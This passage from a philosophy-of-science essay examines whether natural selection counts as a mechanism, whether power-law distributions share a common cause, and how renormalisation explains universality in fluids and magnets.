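Productive continuity means that each stage of a mechanism brings about the next through what its parts do. Pérez-González and Luque illustrate the difficulty with an example directed at a later definition of Glennan's. Predators see green birds more easily than blue ones and eat more of them, so blue birds become relatively more common although nothing has acted on them. If predators eat 25 of 50 green birds and none of 50 blue ones, the blue share rises from a half to two thirds. Hunting is an ordinary causal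 activity, but the rise in the blue share follows from it by arithmetic. A mechanist could therefore accept the example and say the mechanism ends with the deaths of the green birds.

The regularity problem affects only the definition by Machamer and colleagues, which requires regular changes. Skipper and Millstein argued that if many identical populations of finches lived in identical environments, their beaks would probably evolve in different ways.

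Pérez-González and Luque reply that genetic drift, the effect of chance on which organisms survive and breed, may account for these differences. In the standard models, selection alone has a fixed result, and chance affects the outcome only when the population is finite. They cite a 1957 experiment in which Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky followed two versions of a chromosome in twenty populations of fruit flies. Ten populations started with about 4,000 flies each and ten with about 20, and the results varied more among the populations that started small. This is roughly what theory predicts. According to a formula from the biologist Graham Bell, chance typically shifts the frequency of a variant by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) in one generation, where *p* is the variant's frequency and *N* is the number of organisms. For a variant that half the flies carry, the shift is about 11 percentage points among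 20 flies and less than one point among 4,000. Pérez-González and Luque concede that the models may be idealised, and that some theorists model selection itself as partly random.

Whoever is right about drift, how regular a process's outcomes are does not determine whether its mechanism is the same each time. Transmitter release often fails, but works in much the same way whenever it succeeds. Natural selection could have perfectly predictable results even if crabs caused it in one place and antibiotics in another.

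### Barros's two-level mechanism

Despite the problems they raised, Skipper and Millstein concluded that the mechanists had the resources to describe natural selection, and suggested a concept of mechanism that allows for chance. Benjamin Barros developed one in 2008. He calls a mechanism *stochastic* if one can predict its result only as a probability, and *biased* if that probability is above 50 per cent. He considers natural selection a biased stochastic mechanism because it only has to work the same way more than half the time under the same conditions.

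Barros's mechanism has two levels. At the individual level, a crab attacks a snail and is more likely to succeed if the shell is high-spired. At the population level, crab predation turns a population with both high and low spires into one with mostly low spires. He holds that neither level fully explains adaptation without the other. To generalize from snails to natural selection, he redrew the population-level diagram so that it no longer referred to any particular population.

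Pérez-González and Luque object to treating populations as parts of the mechanism. A mechanism is supposed to explain what a whole does by what its smaller parts do, whereas a sequence of states of the same population stays at one level. They also find it odd that Barros defines a population as an abstract entity and then uses populations as the parts of something concrete. This second objection may be only about wording, because Barros could define a population as the organisms themselves. The first is harder to answer, and it makes the individual level essential to his account.

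### Havstad's objections

Barros diagrammed the individual level for snails but not for natural selection in general. Havstad points out that his general account is therefore incomplete by his own standard. She fills the gap by generalising his individual-level diagram in the same way, and argues that the result is no longer specific to natural selection, because it also fits a person picking black marbles out of a bowl and leaving the red ones, or a sieve that retains large particles.

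The parts of the completed account are sources of selective pressure, populations of selected entities and acts of selection. Havstad objects that these descriptions identify each part only by its role, just as "the respirator" does. They don't specify what the parts are or what the parts do.

Havstad thinks that variation among cases, not a lack of information, keeps biologists from filling in the account of natural selection. "DNA to RNA to protein" was once just as bare, but molecular biology was young then, and molecular biologists later added the detail. Evolutionary theory is a mature field with plenty of detail about particular cases. Finches have beaks suited to the local seeds, moths have colours that hide them from birds, and bacteria resist antibiotics. The participants in these cases include seeds, birds, tree trunks and drugs, and they do very different things.

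The maturity of the field is only indirect evidence, since mature fields still make discoveries. Adding detail to the schema gives better evidence. The schema for gene expression still applies to almost every gene in every cell after we specify that an enzyme called RNA polymerase makes the RNA copy. But if we specify in the schema for natural selection that the source of selective pressure is a crab, it no longer applies to moths or bacteria, and learning more about crabs will not change that.

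The marble example is easier to answer. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a similar case, in which kindergarten children choose among coloured candies. According to the article, this is not natural selection because candies do not form lineages that reproduce themselves. Adding reproduction and inheritance to Barros's schema would therefore exclude the candies, the marbles and the sieve.

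How much the marbles matter also depends on what "natural selection" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current article, some philosophers use the term for a single element of Darwin's process. The Price equation, for example, divides evolutionary change into separate terms, including one for selection and another for inheritance. Millstein has defined selection as discriminate sampling, which roughly means that differences between organisms affect which ones leave offspring. Picking marbles by colour is also discriminate sampling, so a schema for selection in this narrow sense should be expected to fit marbles, but a schema for Darwin's whole process should not.

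Adding reproduction and inheritance only partly answers the complaint about roles. A biologist can establish that snails reproduce and pass on their shell shape without knowing whether anything selects among them, so the organisms pass Havstad's test. The sources of selective pressure still fail it, because crabs, birds and antibiotics have little in common except that they affect which variants leave more offspring.

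### Darden and Cain's schema for selection

As Havstad acknowledges, others had already noticed that a general description of natural selection also fits other things. In *Selection Type Theories* (1989), Darden and Cain set out to produce such a description. They wanted an abstract account of a family of theories that each explain how one thing becomes adapted to another, and they hoped it would help scientists construct new theories of the same type.

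Besides natural selection, the family includes the clonal selection theory of antibodies. The body has many immune cells that make different antibodies, and an invading substance binds to the few cells whose antibodies fit it. Those cells then multiply. The family also includes theories of brain function in which some connections between nerve cells grow stronger at the expense of others. In outline, each theory starts with a set of varied things that interact with their surroundings. Some do better than others because of how they differ, and these benefit in the longer run.

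Darden and Cain derived their schema from natural selection and found that it fitted the other two theories with very little revision. The exception was the final gain, because connections in the brain do not reproduce as organisms do. They suggested replacing "reproduction" with "reproduction or amplification or reinforcement", unless someone found a more abstract term. The requirement of cohesion excludes such lists of alternatives from an explanation. The list is less of a problem here because Darden and Cain were describing a family of theories and did not claim that its members share a mechanism.

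Havstad uses their work to show that schemas form a hierarchy, in which a description can be both a schema for the cases below it and an instance of the schema above it. The table applies her hierarchy to the snails.

| Level | What it covers | What does the selecting |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter | A crab crushes a high-spired snail but fails to crush a low-spired one | That crab |
| One population | Crabs prey on a population of snails, and low spires spread | Crabs |
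| Selection among organisms | Snails, finches, moths and bacteria become adapted to their surroundings | Predators, food supplies, drugs and anything else that affects survival or reproduction |
| Natural selection | Selection among organisms, genes and perhaps groups | Anything that affects how well they reproduce |
| Selection in general | All of these, together with antibodies and connections in the brain | Anything that makes some variants multiply or grow stronger |

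Havstad accepts that one can describe a mechanism for a single encounter or for a particular population. She thinks this explains why biologists so often call natural selection a mechanism. In more general descriptions, the parts become "selectees" and "selectors", and she no longer finds a mechanism. Natural selection in general is an abstract process, and describing it answers "What is it?" but not "How does it work?"

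After faulting Barros's version, she seems to concede more, saying that a better account may be possible and that her own discussion suggests natural selection "might be well characterized as an abstract mechanism". She then argues that this requires so much abstraction that no parts or activities can be specified, and that mechanists would have to change the aims of their project to accept it. She ultimately concedes a legitimate general schema with real mechanisms beneath it. On her account, every case of natural selection can have a mechanism even though natural selection in general does not.

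### A wider notion of mechanism

Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson defended the opposite conclusion in 2010. According to Pérez-González and Luque, Illari and Williamson argue that natural selection is a mechanism for adaptation, and that investigators find its parts by asking what contributes to adaptation. The parts include populations, organisms and cells, and the mechanism's activities include reproduction and the recombination of genes.

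This is a serious challenge to Havstad's test, because ordinary mechanistic explanations also identify parts by their roles. Physiologists use terms such as "receptor", "channel" and "pump", which describe what a part does. If identifying a part by its role were always a flaw, many explanations in physiology would be flawed too.

But neurobiologists who have found a calcium channel by its role can then describe the protein, and the description will hold for other calcium channels. No similar description fits everything that exerts selective pressure. Havstad's test is best understood as requiring a further description of this kind, though investigators may still use roles to find parts.

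Illari and Williamson themselves say that natural selection has no single form of organisation across all cases, except at a certain level of abstraction, though each concrete case has parts organised in space and time. Havstad could accept this. Both sides agree that the cases vary and that individual cases have mechanisms, but they disagree about how abstract a description can become before it stops describing a mechanism.

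In 2016, Lane DesAutels strengthened Illari and Williamson's position by distinguishing two kinds of regularity. A mechanism has *process regularity* if its parts behave in roughly the same way each time, and *product regularity* if it has roughly the same result each time. Protein synthesis, a textbook mechanism, has only process regularity, since it makes many different proteins by the same steps. DesAutels argues that natural selection also has process regularity, and that its irregular results come from outside influences that can disturb any mechanism.

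The comparison holds within the snail population, where one crab attack is much like another, but it is less convincing across populations. Crabs crushing shells and antibiotics poisoning bacteria are "roughly the same" process only if we describe both as selection, and Havstad disputes whether that description is enough. DesAutels also distinguishes *abstract regularity*, the ability of a mechanism type to cover different tokens, from *concrete regularity*, its ability to give a detailed account of them. In these terms, gene expression has a good deal of both, while natural selection in general has plenty of abstract regularity but very little concrete regularity.

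Pérez-González and Luque dispute the assumption that natural selection is for adaptation. They use Lewontin's example of a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an insect lays, although food for the young is limited. The mutation spreads quickly, but the population ends up with as many adults as before and more larvae competing for the same food. It may even be more likely to die out. Natural selection has favoured the mutation without making the insects better suited to their environment.

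One could say instead that natural selection is a mechanism for reproductive success. Pérez-González and Luque reply that this raises a problem, because on Illari and Williamson's view, choosing a different phenomenon can change the mechanism's parts and boundaries. They add that natural selection has several effects, such as changing gene frequencies and altering the variation within and between populations. If each effect defined its own mechanism, there would be several mechanisms where biologists see one cause.

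They would also like a mechanistic framework to cover the other main causes of evolution: mutation, migration and drift. They argue that calling some of these deterministic mechanisms and others stochastic ones would not be enough, because it is unclear what biologists would learn from the shared label. They are also dissatisfied with Glennan's much broader 2017 definition, partly because it requires parts to be reasonably stable, whereas organisms change during selection, as when a male loses an eye in a fight. This objection seems weak, because a snail that loses an eye is still recognisably the same snail. The charge of heterogeneity is more serious, since a definition broad enough to cover every evolutionary cause may group together causes that have little in common.

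### What is at stake

Levy argues that participants in this dispute often have different questions in mind, because "mechanism" is used for three separate theses. *Causal mechanism* is the view that one thing causes another because of an underlying mechanism, at least outside fundamental physics. *Explanatory mechanism* is the view that explaining a phenomenon means describing its underlying parts and their organisation. *Strategic mechanism* is the view that some systems are best studied like machines, by taking them apart and assigning a task to each part.

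Natural selection poses little threat to causal mechanism. If it is not a cause, as some philosophers believe, it does not test the thesis. In *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity*, Millstein defends the view that it is a causal process rather than only a statistical summary of what happens to individual organisms. If she is right, organisms living, breeding and dying will underlie that process. Levy thinks that mechanists might then need to reword their definitions but would have no reason to give up their view of causation. It does not matter that cases of selection share no common type of mechanism, because each case needs only a mechanism of its own.

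Explanatory mechanism is more vulnerable. Levy cites Strevens, who argues that in some cases of natural selection the best explanation describes statistical patterns in the population and leaves out the underlying parts. This could be true even if every death had a definite physical cause. If Strevens is right, natural selection can have a good general explanation that is not mechanistic.

Strategic mechanism is about whether the method helps researchers. Levy discusses a suggestion by John Matthewson and Brett Calcott that biologists may usefully represent natural selection as a mechanism even if it isn't one. A flow chart could help someone think about snails and crabs without implying that a population has parts as a clock does. This is a modest defence of Barros's diagrams, and Havstad's objections mostly don't affect it, because she denies only that natural selection in general is a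 mechanism.

### Can a schema that fits too much still explain?

Havstad holds that an account cannot sufficiently explain a particular phenomenon if it also covers many other processes. She compares using such an account to explaining melanoma, a skin cancer, by unregulated cell growth, which is common to cancers and does not explain what is distinctive about melanoma.

Her principle seems too strict when stated so generally. Diffusion explains how oxygen crosses a gill, even though it also explains how tea spreads through hot water. A schema can explain a phenomenon without applying only to it, as long as it shows how the phenomenon depends on something else. "Oxygen crosses a thinner layer faster" relates the speed of crossing to the thickness of the layer, but "whatever selects does the selecting" doesn't relate selection to anything else.

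By this standard, Barros's generalised account explains very little, but an account that includes inheritance explains more. The latter implies that the low-spired snails would stop becoming more common if both shapes survived equally well, and that their gains would not accumulate if the young did not inherit their parents' shape. Similar statements hold for moths and bacteria. They help explain how a small advantage can make a rare variant common over many generations, which a handful of black marbles cannot illustrate because marbles do not reproduce. That answers a "how" question, so Havstad's division between saying what natural selection is and saying how it works looks too sharp.

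The general account of natural selection takes survival rates as given. To explain why low-spired snails survive more often, a biologist has to study how crabs attack shells, and the answer will not help explain why some bacteria survive an antibiotic.

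## Power laws: one curve from many processes

Natural selection always involves things that vary and leave descendants. Some descriptions of phenomena are even more general and specify only the shape of a curve. The best-known example is the *power-law distribution*, which researchers have reported for word frequencies, city sizes, links between web pages and much else.

Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review from 2005, introduces these distributions by comparing people with towns. The tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest, but the largest city in the United States had at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. Heights cluster around a typical value and town sizes do not. A quantity *x* follows a power law if the probability of a value near *x* is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power:

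*p*(*x*) = *C* × *x*^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly large values become rare, and the constant *C* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α is 2, a value twice as large is a quarter as likely, whether *x* goes from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 1 million to 2 million. Because the same ratio holds at every size, physicists call such distributions *scale-free*. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a downward-sloping straight line. Real data usually fit the line only above some minimum value, in the range statisticians call the tail.

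### Why researchers suspected a common cause

Newman reports that the large number of power laws led many scientists to wonder whether a single, simple mechanism produces them all. Physics World's *Pondering the Power Law* describes the argument that if earthquakes and measles outbreaks follow the same power law, their dynamics must be alike in some basic way. This reasoning had already succeeded in physics, where unrelated materials behave alike near critical points.

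The idea became especially popular in the study of networks, where a node's *degree* is the number of links it has. In 1999, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported power-law degree distributions in three very different networks. According to Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, they considered this pattern universal, whatever the networks were made of, and attributed it to a single growth process. Physics World's *The Physics of the Web* compares such networks to airline route maps, on which most airports have few connections and a few hubs have many.

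### Growth in which the large gain more

The statistician Udny Yule had worked out a similar growth process in 1925 to explain why a few genera of plants contain far more species than the rest. In his model every species has the same chance of splitting in two, so a genus with ten species gains new ones ten times as fast as a genus with one. Occasionally a new species is distinctive enough to found a new genus. Suppose this happens once for every *m* species that join existing genera. Newman derives the curve as follows.

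1. When there are *n* genera, there are *n*(*m* + 1) species. The next species to join an existing genus has a *k* / [*n*(*m* + 1)] chance of joining a particular genus that has *k* species.
2. Since *m* species join existing genera before the next new genus appears, a genus of size *k* gains *mk* / [*n*(*m* + 1)] species on average in that time.
3. Let *p*(*k*) be the fraction of genera with *k* species, so that there are *n* × *p*(*k*) of them. Multiplying this by the average gain shows that *mk* × *p*(*k*) / (*m* + 1) genera grow from size *k* to *k* + 1. By the same reasoning, *m*(*k* − 1) × *p*(*k* − 1) / (*m* + 1) genera grow from *k* − 1 to *k*.
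4. After a long time the fractions stop changing. When the number of genera rises from *n* to *n* + 1, the number of size *k* must then rise by *p*(*k*), which has to equal the arrivals minus the departures: *p*(*k*) = [*m* / (*m* + 1)] × [(*k* − 1) × *p*(*k* − 1) − *k* × *p*(*k*)].
5. Collecting the terms in *p*(*k*) gives *p*(*k*) = *p*(*k* − 1) × (*k* − 1) / (*k* + 1 + 1/*m*).
6. For large *k*, the fraction on the right is close to 1 − (2 + 1/*m*)/*k*. In a power law, each term is about 1 − α/*k* times the one before. The tail is therefore a power law with α = 2 + 1/*m*.

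Genera with one species need a separate equation, because no genus reaches that size by growing and exactly one new genus appears at each step. That equation gives *p*(1) = (*m* + 1) / (2*m* + 1).

Flowering plants have about three species per genus, so *m* is about 2 and α should be 2.5. The model then predicts that 60 per cent of genera have one species, 17 per cent have two and 8 per cent have three. Genera with one species are 3.5 times as common as genera with two. Genera with 10 are about 5.2 times as common as genera with 20, and genera with 100 are about 5.6 times as common as genera with 200. These ratios approach the ratio for a pure power law with this exponent, which is 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

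Yule and his colleague Willis had measured an exponent of 2.5 ± 0.1. Newman thinks the model's agreement with this value is probably a coincidence, since the model ignores extinction.

Herbert Simon later applied the process to city sizes, and others applied it to citations of scientific papers. In Barabási and Albert's version, called *preferential attachment*, new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. A new paper has no citations, so if papers gained citations in proportion to those they had, it would never get any. Modellers therefore make the gains proportional to *k* + *c*, where *c* is a constant. The exponent is then 2 + *c*/*m*, where *m* is now the number of citations or links added for each new paper or page. Barabási and Albert's model in effect sets *c* equal to *m*, which gives an exponent of 3. Newman sees no good reason for this choice, and notes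 that links to web sites have an exponent of about 2.2, which would require *c* to be about 0.2*m*. Since a suitable *c* can produce any exponent above 2, a good fit is only weak evidence for the model.

"Gains are proportional to size" is more informative than "whatever selects" because it is a claim about rates that could be false. But gains can be proportional to size for different reasons. Large genera gain species faster because every species can split, while much-cited papers gain citations faster because readers come across them more often. Even the cases that fit Yule's process may therefore share only part of their mechanisms.

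### Random typing

The psychologist George Miller showed that word frequencies can follow a power law without any growth. In his example, a monkey hits the space bar with probability *s* and otherwise hits one of *A* letters at random. Each letter has probability (1 − *s*)/*A*, or 1/*D*, where *D* = *A*/(1 − *s*).

1. There are *A*^*y* possible words of *y* letters.
2. To type a particular one, the monkey has to hit *y* correct letters and then the space bar, so the word's frequency is *x* = *s* / *D*^*y*.
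3. Solving for length gives *y* = ln(*s*/*x*) / ln *D*.
4. Most of the words that are at least as frequent as *x* have the full *y* letters, because each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words. The number of such words is therefore roughly proportional to *A*^*y*, which is (*s*/*x*)^(ln *A* / ln *D*).
5. Counting the words at or above each frequency gives a power law whose exponent is 1 less than α. Hence α = 1 + ln *A* / ln *D*.

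If the alphabet has 26 letters and one character in five is a space, *D* is 32.5 and α is about 1.94. The table gives the expected counts, with two spaces in a row counted as an empty word.

| Letters in the word | Possible words | Expected uses of each per million words typed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 6,154 |
| 2 | 676 | 189 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 5.8 |

Each extra letter makes words 26 times more numerous and each word 32.5 times less frequent. On logarithmic axes, these factors become a fixed step across and a fixed step down, so the points lie on a straight line. This power law depends on combining two exponentials, one for the number of words and one for their frequency.

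Reed and Hughes, whose work Newman describes, found the same combination in population growth. If populations grow exponentially and each has a constant chance of dying out, their sizes at extinction follow a power law. The algebra is the same as for the monkey at the keyboard, even though the mechanism is different.

### Other routes to the same curve

Newman's review covers several more processes:

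- If a quantity fluctuates around zero, its reciprocal has a power-law tail with exponent 2, because values close to zero have enormous reciprocals.
- The time a random walk takes to return to its starting point follows a power law with exponent 3/2, which might describe how long genera survive.
- Some systems may drive themselves to a critical point, as in a model where trees sprout at random and lightning burns down whichever connected clump it strikes.
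- A forester who plants trees in blocks, with smaller blocks where fires start more often, gets fire sizes that approximately follow a power law.
- If stresses of varying strength wipe out every species that cannot tolerate them, and new species with random tolerances take their place, the sizes of the extinctions roughly follow a power law.
- The waiting times between new records in a randomly fluctuating quantity follow a power law with exponent 1.

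Some critics of a universal explanation concluded that power laws should not have surprised anyone, given how many processes generate them.

### Evidence beyond the curve

A distribution shows how many things there are of each size, but not which things they are, how they reached that size or how they relate to one another. The processes differ in those missing details, so researchers cannot identify the process from the curve alone.

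The exponent can help distinguish these two processes because, in their simplest forms, random typing always gives an exponent below 2 and Yule's process always gives one above 2. But the estimates have to be accurate enough to show which side of 2 the exponent is on. For the words in *Moby Dick*, Newman's estimate is 2.20. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives 1.95. Newman's fit includes every word, while the later one includes only words that occur about seven times or more.

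Word lengths are better evidence, because random typing implies that the number of distinct words grows exponentially with length, and Newman finds no such growth in *Moby Dick*. Most long strings of letters are not words in any language. Newman does find the exponential distribution that the argument requires when he measures a word's length in bits of information. However, a word's information is calculated from its frequency, so this finding restates the power law without explaining it.

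Researchers can test preferential attachment directly against dated records of growth, such as citations. Newman estimates that *c* would have to be about 8.6 to match data on scientific citations. A paper with 100 citations should then gain new ones about 5.8 times as fast as a paper with 10, since 108.6 / 18.6 is about 5.8. Finding this pattern would not confirm preferential attachment, because papers that were better from the start would also keep gaining more citations. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare papers of similar quality that happened to get different numbers of early citations.

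For networks, the pattern of links is another source of evidence. Six nodes with two links each can form one ring or two separate triangles, and both arrangements have the same degree distribution. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* describes the larger networks that can share a given power-law set of degrees as extremely diverse, though the most unusual ones are rare. Rare arrangements still matter if someone designed the network. *Lessons from "A First-Principles Approach to Understanding the Internet's Router-Level Topology"* (2019) therefore recommends that researchers study the Internet's architecture first instead of treating its links as the outcome of a random process.

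### Testing whether the curve is there

For a long time, researchers identified power laws by plotting data on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line. This method can be badly wrong. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, one common version of it gave 1.5. They proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. Estimate where the tail begins and which exponent makes the data in it most probable.
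2. Generate thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fit each of them in the same way. Reject the power law if no more than 10 per cent of them deviate from their own fits as much as the real data do.
3. Compare the power law with other curves by calculating how probable each makes the data.

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 data sets that researchers had claimed follow power laws. Seventeen passed its goodness-of-fit test, including city populations and citations, while seven failed, including earthquakes and personal wealth. Passing was often weak evidence for a power law, because another curve fitted about as well. Only the data on word frequencies gave truly convincing evidence.

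The *log-normal* distribution is the hardest to distinguish from a power law. It arises when many random factors multiply together, as when an investment grows by a different percentage each year. Its curve bends slowly on logarithmic axes. Newman calculates that, for a product of 100 random numbers that typically vary by a factor of about 2.7, the bend becomes apparent only over more than four orders of magnitude. Many data sets cover a narrower range.

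Setting a lower limit on the product turns the log-normal distribution into a true power law. A small change to one process can therefore change the type of curve, while very different processes can produce the same type, so even a perfect test for power laws would not reliably distinguish mechanisms.

### How common are scale-free networks?

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied these methods to 928 networks, about half of them biological. Many had more than one degree distribution. A network with directed links, for example, has one for incoming links and another for outgoing links. The researchers therefore converted each network into one or more simple versions, and discarded versions with too many or too few links to be plausibly scale-free. They then sorted the networks by the strength of the evidence for scale-free structure. The last column excludes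 a group of fungal networks that made up 28 per cent of the collection and showed no evidence of a power law.

| Category | Requirement | All networks | Without fungal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival curve fits better in at least half of the versions | 46% | 65% |
| Weakest | The power law passes the test of fit in at least half | 29% | 40% |
| Weak | As for Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% | 27% |
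| Strong | As for Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half | 10% | 13% |
| Strongest | As for Strong in at least 90%, and Super-Weak in at least 95% | 4% | 5% |

The categories overlap, and 49 per cent of the networks met none of the requirements. The log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48 per cent of networks and worse in 12 per cent, and neither fitted clearly better in the rest. No social network reached the Strong category, but 28 per cent of technological networks did. All three airport networks failed every test, although power-law networks are often compared to airline maps.

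Broido and Clauset consider this variety consistent with the view that no single universal mechanism explains the structure of networks. The variety counts against any mechanism that always produces power laws. But they point out that some variants of preferential attachment produce other curves, so networks with different curves could still have grown in similar ways. Studies of particular kinds of network give them stronger evidence that networks form in different ways. They cite good evidence for preferential attachment in scientific citations, and a well-established model of molecular networks based on duplication and mutation.

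### What counts as a power law

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, object that nobody should expect pure power laws in real networks, which are full of noise. Even preferential attachment does not produce a pure one, as the changing ratios in Yule's model illustrate. They define a distribution as a power law if the share of nodes with more than *k* links equals

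ℓ(*k*) × *k*^(−*a*)

where *a* is α − 1 and ℓ(*k*) is a *slowly varying* function, meaning that ℓ(*tk*)/ℓ(*k*) approaches 1 for any fixed *t* as *k* grows. The logarithm is an example. Doubling *k* from 1,000 raises its logarithm by 10 per cent, but doubling it from 1 million raises it by only 5 per cent. In a pure power law, ℓ is constant.

Voitalov and colleagues estimated the exponent α for 115 networks by three methods, and counted a network as a power law if all three estimates were below 5, a limit they admit is arbitrary. By this standard, 49 per cent of the undirected networks have power-law degrees. Among the directed networks, 24 per cent have them for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82 per cent for at least one of the two. These figures are not directly comparable with Broido and Clauset's 4 per cent, because both the criteria and the networks differ.

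A drawback of the broader definition is that it concerns only what happens as *k* grows without limit, so a distribution can have any shape up to some enormous size and still qualify. Voitalov and colleagues therefore acknowledge that no statistical test on a finite network can establish whether its degrees come from such a distribution. Their estimates are useful for describing networks, but examining a network's degrees could not refute the claim that it is scale-free in this sense.

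*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) tries to get around the problem by taking random samples of different sizes from a network and checking whether their distributions change with size as the theory predicts. It reports that many networks pass this test and concludes that networks are inherently scale-free after all.

Holme traces the dispute to two meanings of "scale-free". Some researchers call a network scale-free if its present links follow a power law, others if its links would approach one were the network to keep growing in the same way forever. A network can meet either definition without meeting the other. Testing the second requires inferring how the network grows, which Holme notes is strictly impossible when nobody has documented its growth. He suggests keeping both meanings but giving them different names.

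### How much a curve reveals about its causes

In *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (*Science*, 2012), Stumpf and Porter argue that most reported power laws have poor statistical support, and that researchers rarely know enough about the underlying mechanisms for the label to be useful. *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, disputes their claim that the "overwhelming majority" of the power laws that others had examined failed statistical tests. Clauset and colleagues found that 17 of 24 passed, which supports the post, but only one of the 17 was clearly better than its rivals, which supports Stumpf and Porter's more general caution. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), new claims of power laws have continued to appear despite such criticism.

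The mechanistic complaint would stand even if every reported power law were genuine. Yule's process and random typing can both produce power laws, so a power law does not require any particular type of mechanism. Real power laws could still share a mechanism, however, because a process that can produce a curve is not necessarily the one that did. Random typing, for instance, is a poor account of English. Researchers can establish that real cases differ only by studying what produces each of them, as they have begun to do for citations and molecular networks.

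A looser definition of a power law covers more cases, but it cannot give them a common mechanism. A narrower claim is more likely to have a single explanation. For example, "Citation counts among scientific papers have a heavy tail" specifies what is being counted and how the counts grow, as well as the shape of the curve. Researchers can then ask how scientists find and choose the papers they cite, and the answer may hold for most scientific fields without applying to word frequencies or earthquake sizes.

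## Fluids, magnets and sex ratios: a shared explanation without a shared mechanism

Near certain temperatures, fluids and magnets follow the same power laws with the same exponents. Physicists call this likeness *universality*, and they can calculate why most of the differences between fluids and magnets don't affect it. Two systems can follow power laws for unrelated reasons, but universality seems to give very different systems a common explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether that explanation works by citing causes, by citing features the systems share, or in some other way.

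### One exponent for many materials

Water in an open kettle boils abruptly, and the vapour is far less dense than the liquid. If the temperature and pressure rise together in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser until, at water's critical point (374 °C), the two are indistinguishable. A heated magnet changes in a similar way. Each atom has a magnetic direction, or *spin*, that tends to line up with its neighbours' spins. Heat disturbs the alignment, and the overall magnetisation fades to zero at the critical temperature.

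To compare such changes, physicists use an *order parameter*, which Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, defines as a quantity that is zero on one side of a transition and moves away from zero on the other. For a fluid it can be the difference in density between liquid and vapour, and for a magnet it is the magnetisation. Just below the critical temperature *T*c, both follow a power law:

order parameter ∝ (*T*c − *T*)^β

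In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, including neon, oxygen and methane, relative to their values at the critical point. The measurements fell close to a single curve, with β equal to about 1/3. More precise measurements of simple fluids, and of magnets whose spins can point only in two opposite directions, mostly give values of about 0.32 to 0.33, close to the theoretical value of 0.326. Older theories, which replaced the influence of each particle's neighbours with an average over the whole system, predicted 1/2. Halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the order parameter by 20 per cent if β is 0.326, and by 29 per cent if it is 1/2.

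Some properties of these materials are not universal. Xenon's critical temperature is about 17 °C, far below water's, and any explanation of the difference has to include the forces between the molecules. Magnets also don't all have the same exponent. β is about 0.37 when spins can point in any direction, and 1/8 in a film one atom thick whose spins can point in only two directions. Systems that share their exponents belong to the same *universality class*.

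### Average, rescale, repeat

Far from the critical point, a particle's behaviour is related only to that of particles nearby. The typical distance over which fluctuations are related is the *correlation length*, and it grows without limit as the system approaches the critical point. A physicist would then have to follow an enormous number of particles at once, which Sullivan notes is intractable. The *renormalisation group* is a method for getting around this. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, describes a simple version for a flat grid of spins that point up or down:

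1. Divide the grid into blocks of four spins, two by two.
2. Replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the four did. If they are tied, choose at random.
3. Shrink the new grid so that its spins are as far apart as the old ones were.
4. Repeat.

After each round, the physicist works out what interactions between the new spins would produce the new pattern. Each round therefore turns a description of one system into a description of another with a quarter as many spins. Descriptions that the procedure leaves unchanged are called *fixed points*, and a universality class consists of all the systems that end up at the same fixed point. A fluid can belong to the same class as a magnet because physicists can divide its volume into small cells and treat dense cells as "up" and sparse ones as "down".

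The correlation length, measured in grid spacings, halves in every round. If it starts at 64, it falls to 1 after six rounds, and the system no longer looks critical. Only an infinite correlation length remains large after repeated halving, so a system must be exactly at its critical temperature to reach the critical fixed point. A small error in temperature grows with each round, whereas many differences in microscopic detail shrink.

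The exponents come from how fast the errors grow. In three dimensions, with blocks two spins wide, each round multiplies a small distance from the critical temperature by about 3 and halves the correlation length. A system three times as far from the critical temperature therefore has half the correlation length, so the correlation length is proportional to the distance to the power −ln 2 / ln 3, or about −0.63. The factor of 3 depends only on the fixed point, so every system that approaches that point has the same exponent, whatever its molecules are like. A similar calculation gives β.

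### Coins and dice

Sums of coin flips and die rolls are a simpler example of differences that vanish. A coin flip can be scored as −1 or 1, and a die roll by subtracting the average roll, 3.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 1.71. Both scores then have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but their distributions have different shapes. One measure of shape is *K*, the average of the fourth power of the scores, which is 1 for the coin, 1.73 for the die and 3 for a bell curve.

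Now add the scores in pairs and divide each total by √2, which keeps the standard deviation at 1. If *X* and *Y* are two independent scores, the average of (*X* + *Y*)^4 is *K* + 6 + *K*, because the terms with odd powers average to zero and the term 6*X*²*Y*² averages to 6. Dividing by (√2)^4, which is 4, gives

new *K* = (*K* + 3) / 2

Each round therefore halves the distance between *K* and 3.

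| Results in each sum | *K* for coins | *K* for dice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.68 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| 32 | 2.94 | 2.96 |
| 1,024 | 2.998 | 2.999 |

A distribution can have a *K* of 3 without being a bell curve, but the central limit theorem shows that the rest of the shape also approaches a bell curve. The bell curve is a fixed point because adding two quantities that each follow it and rescaling gives the same bell curve again.

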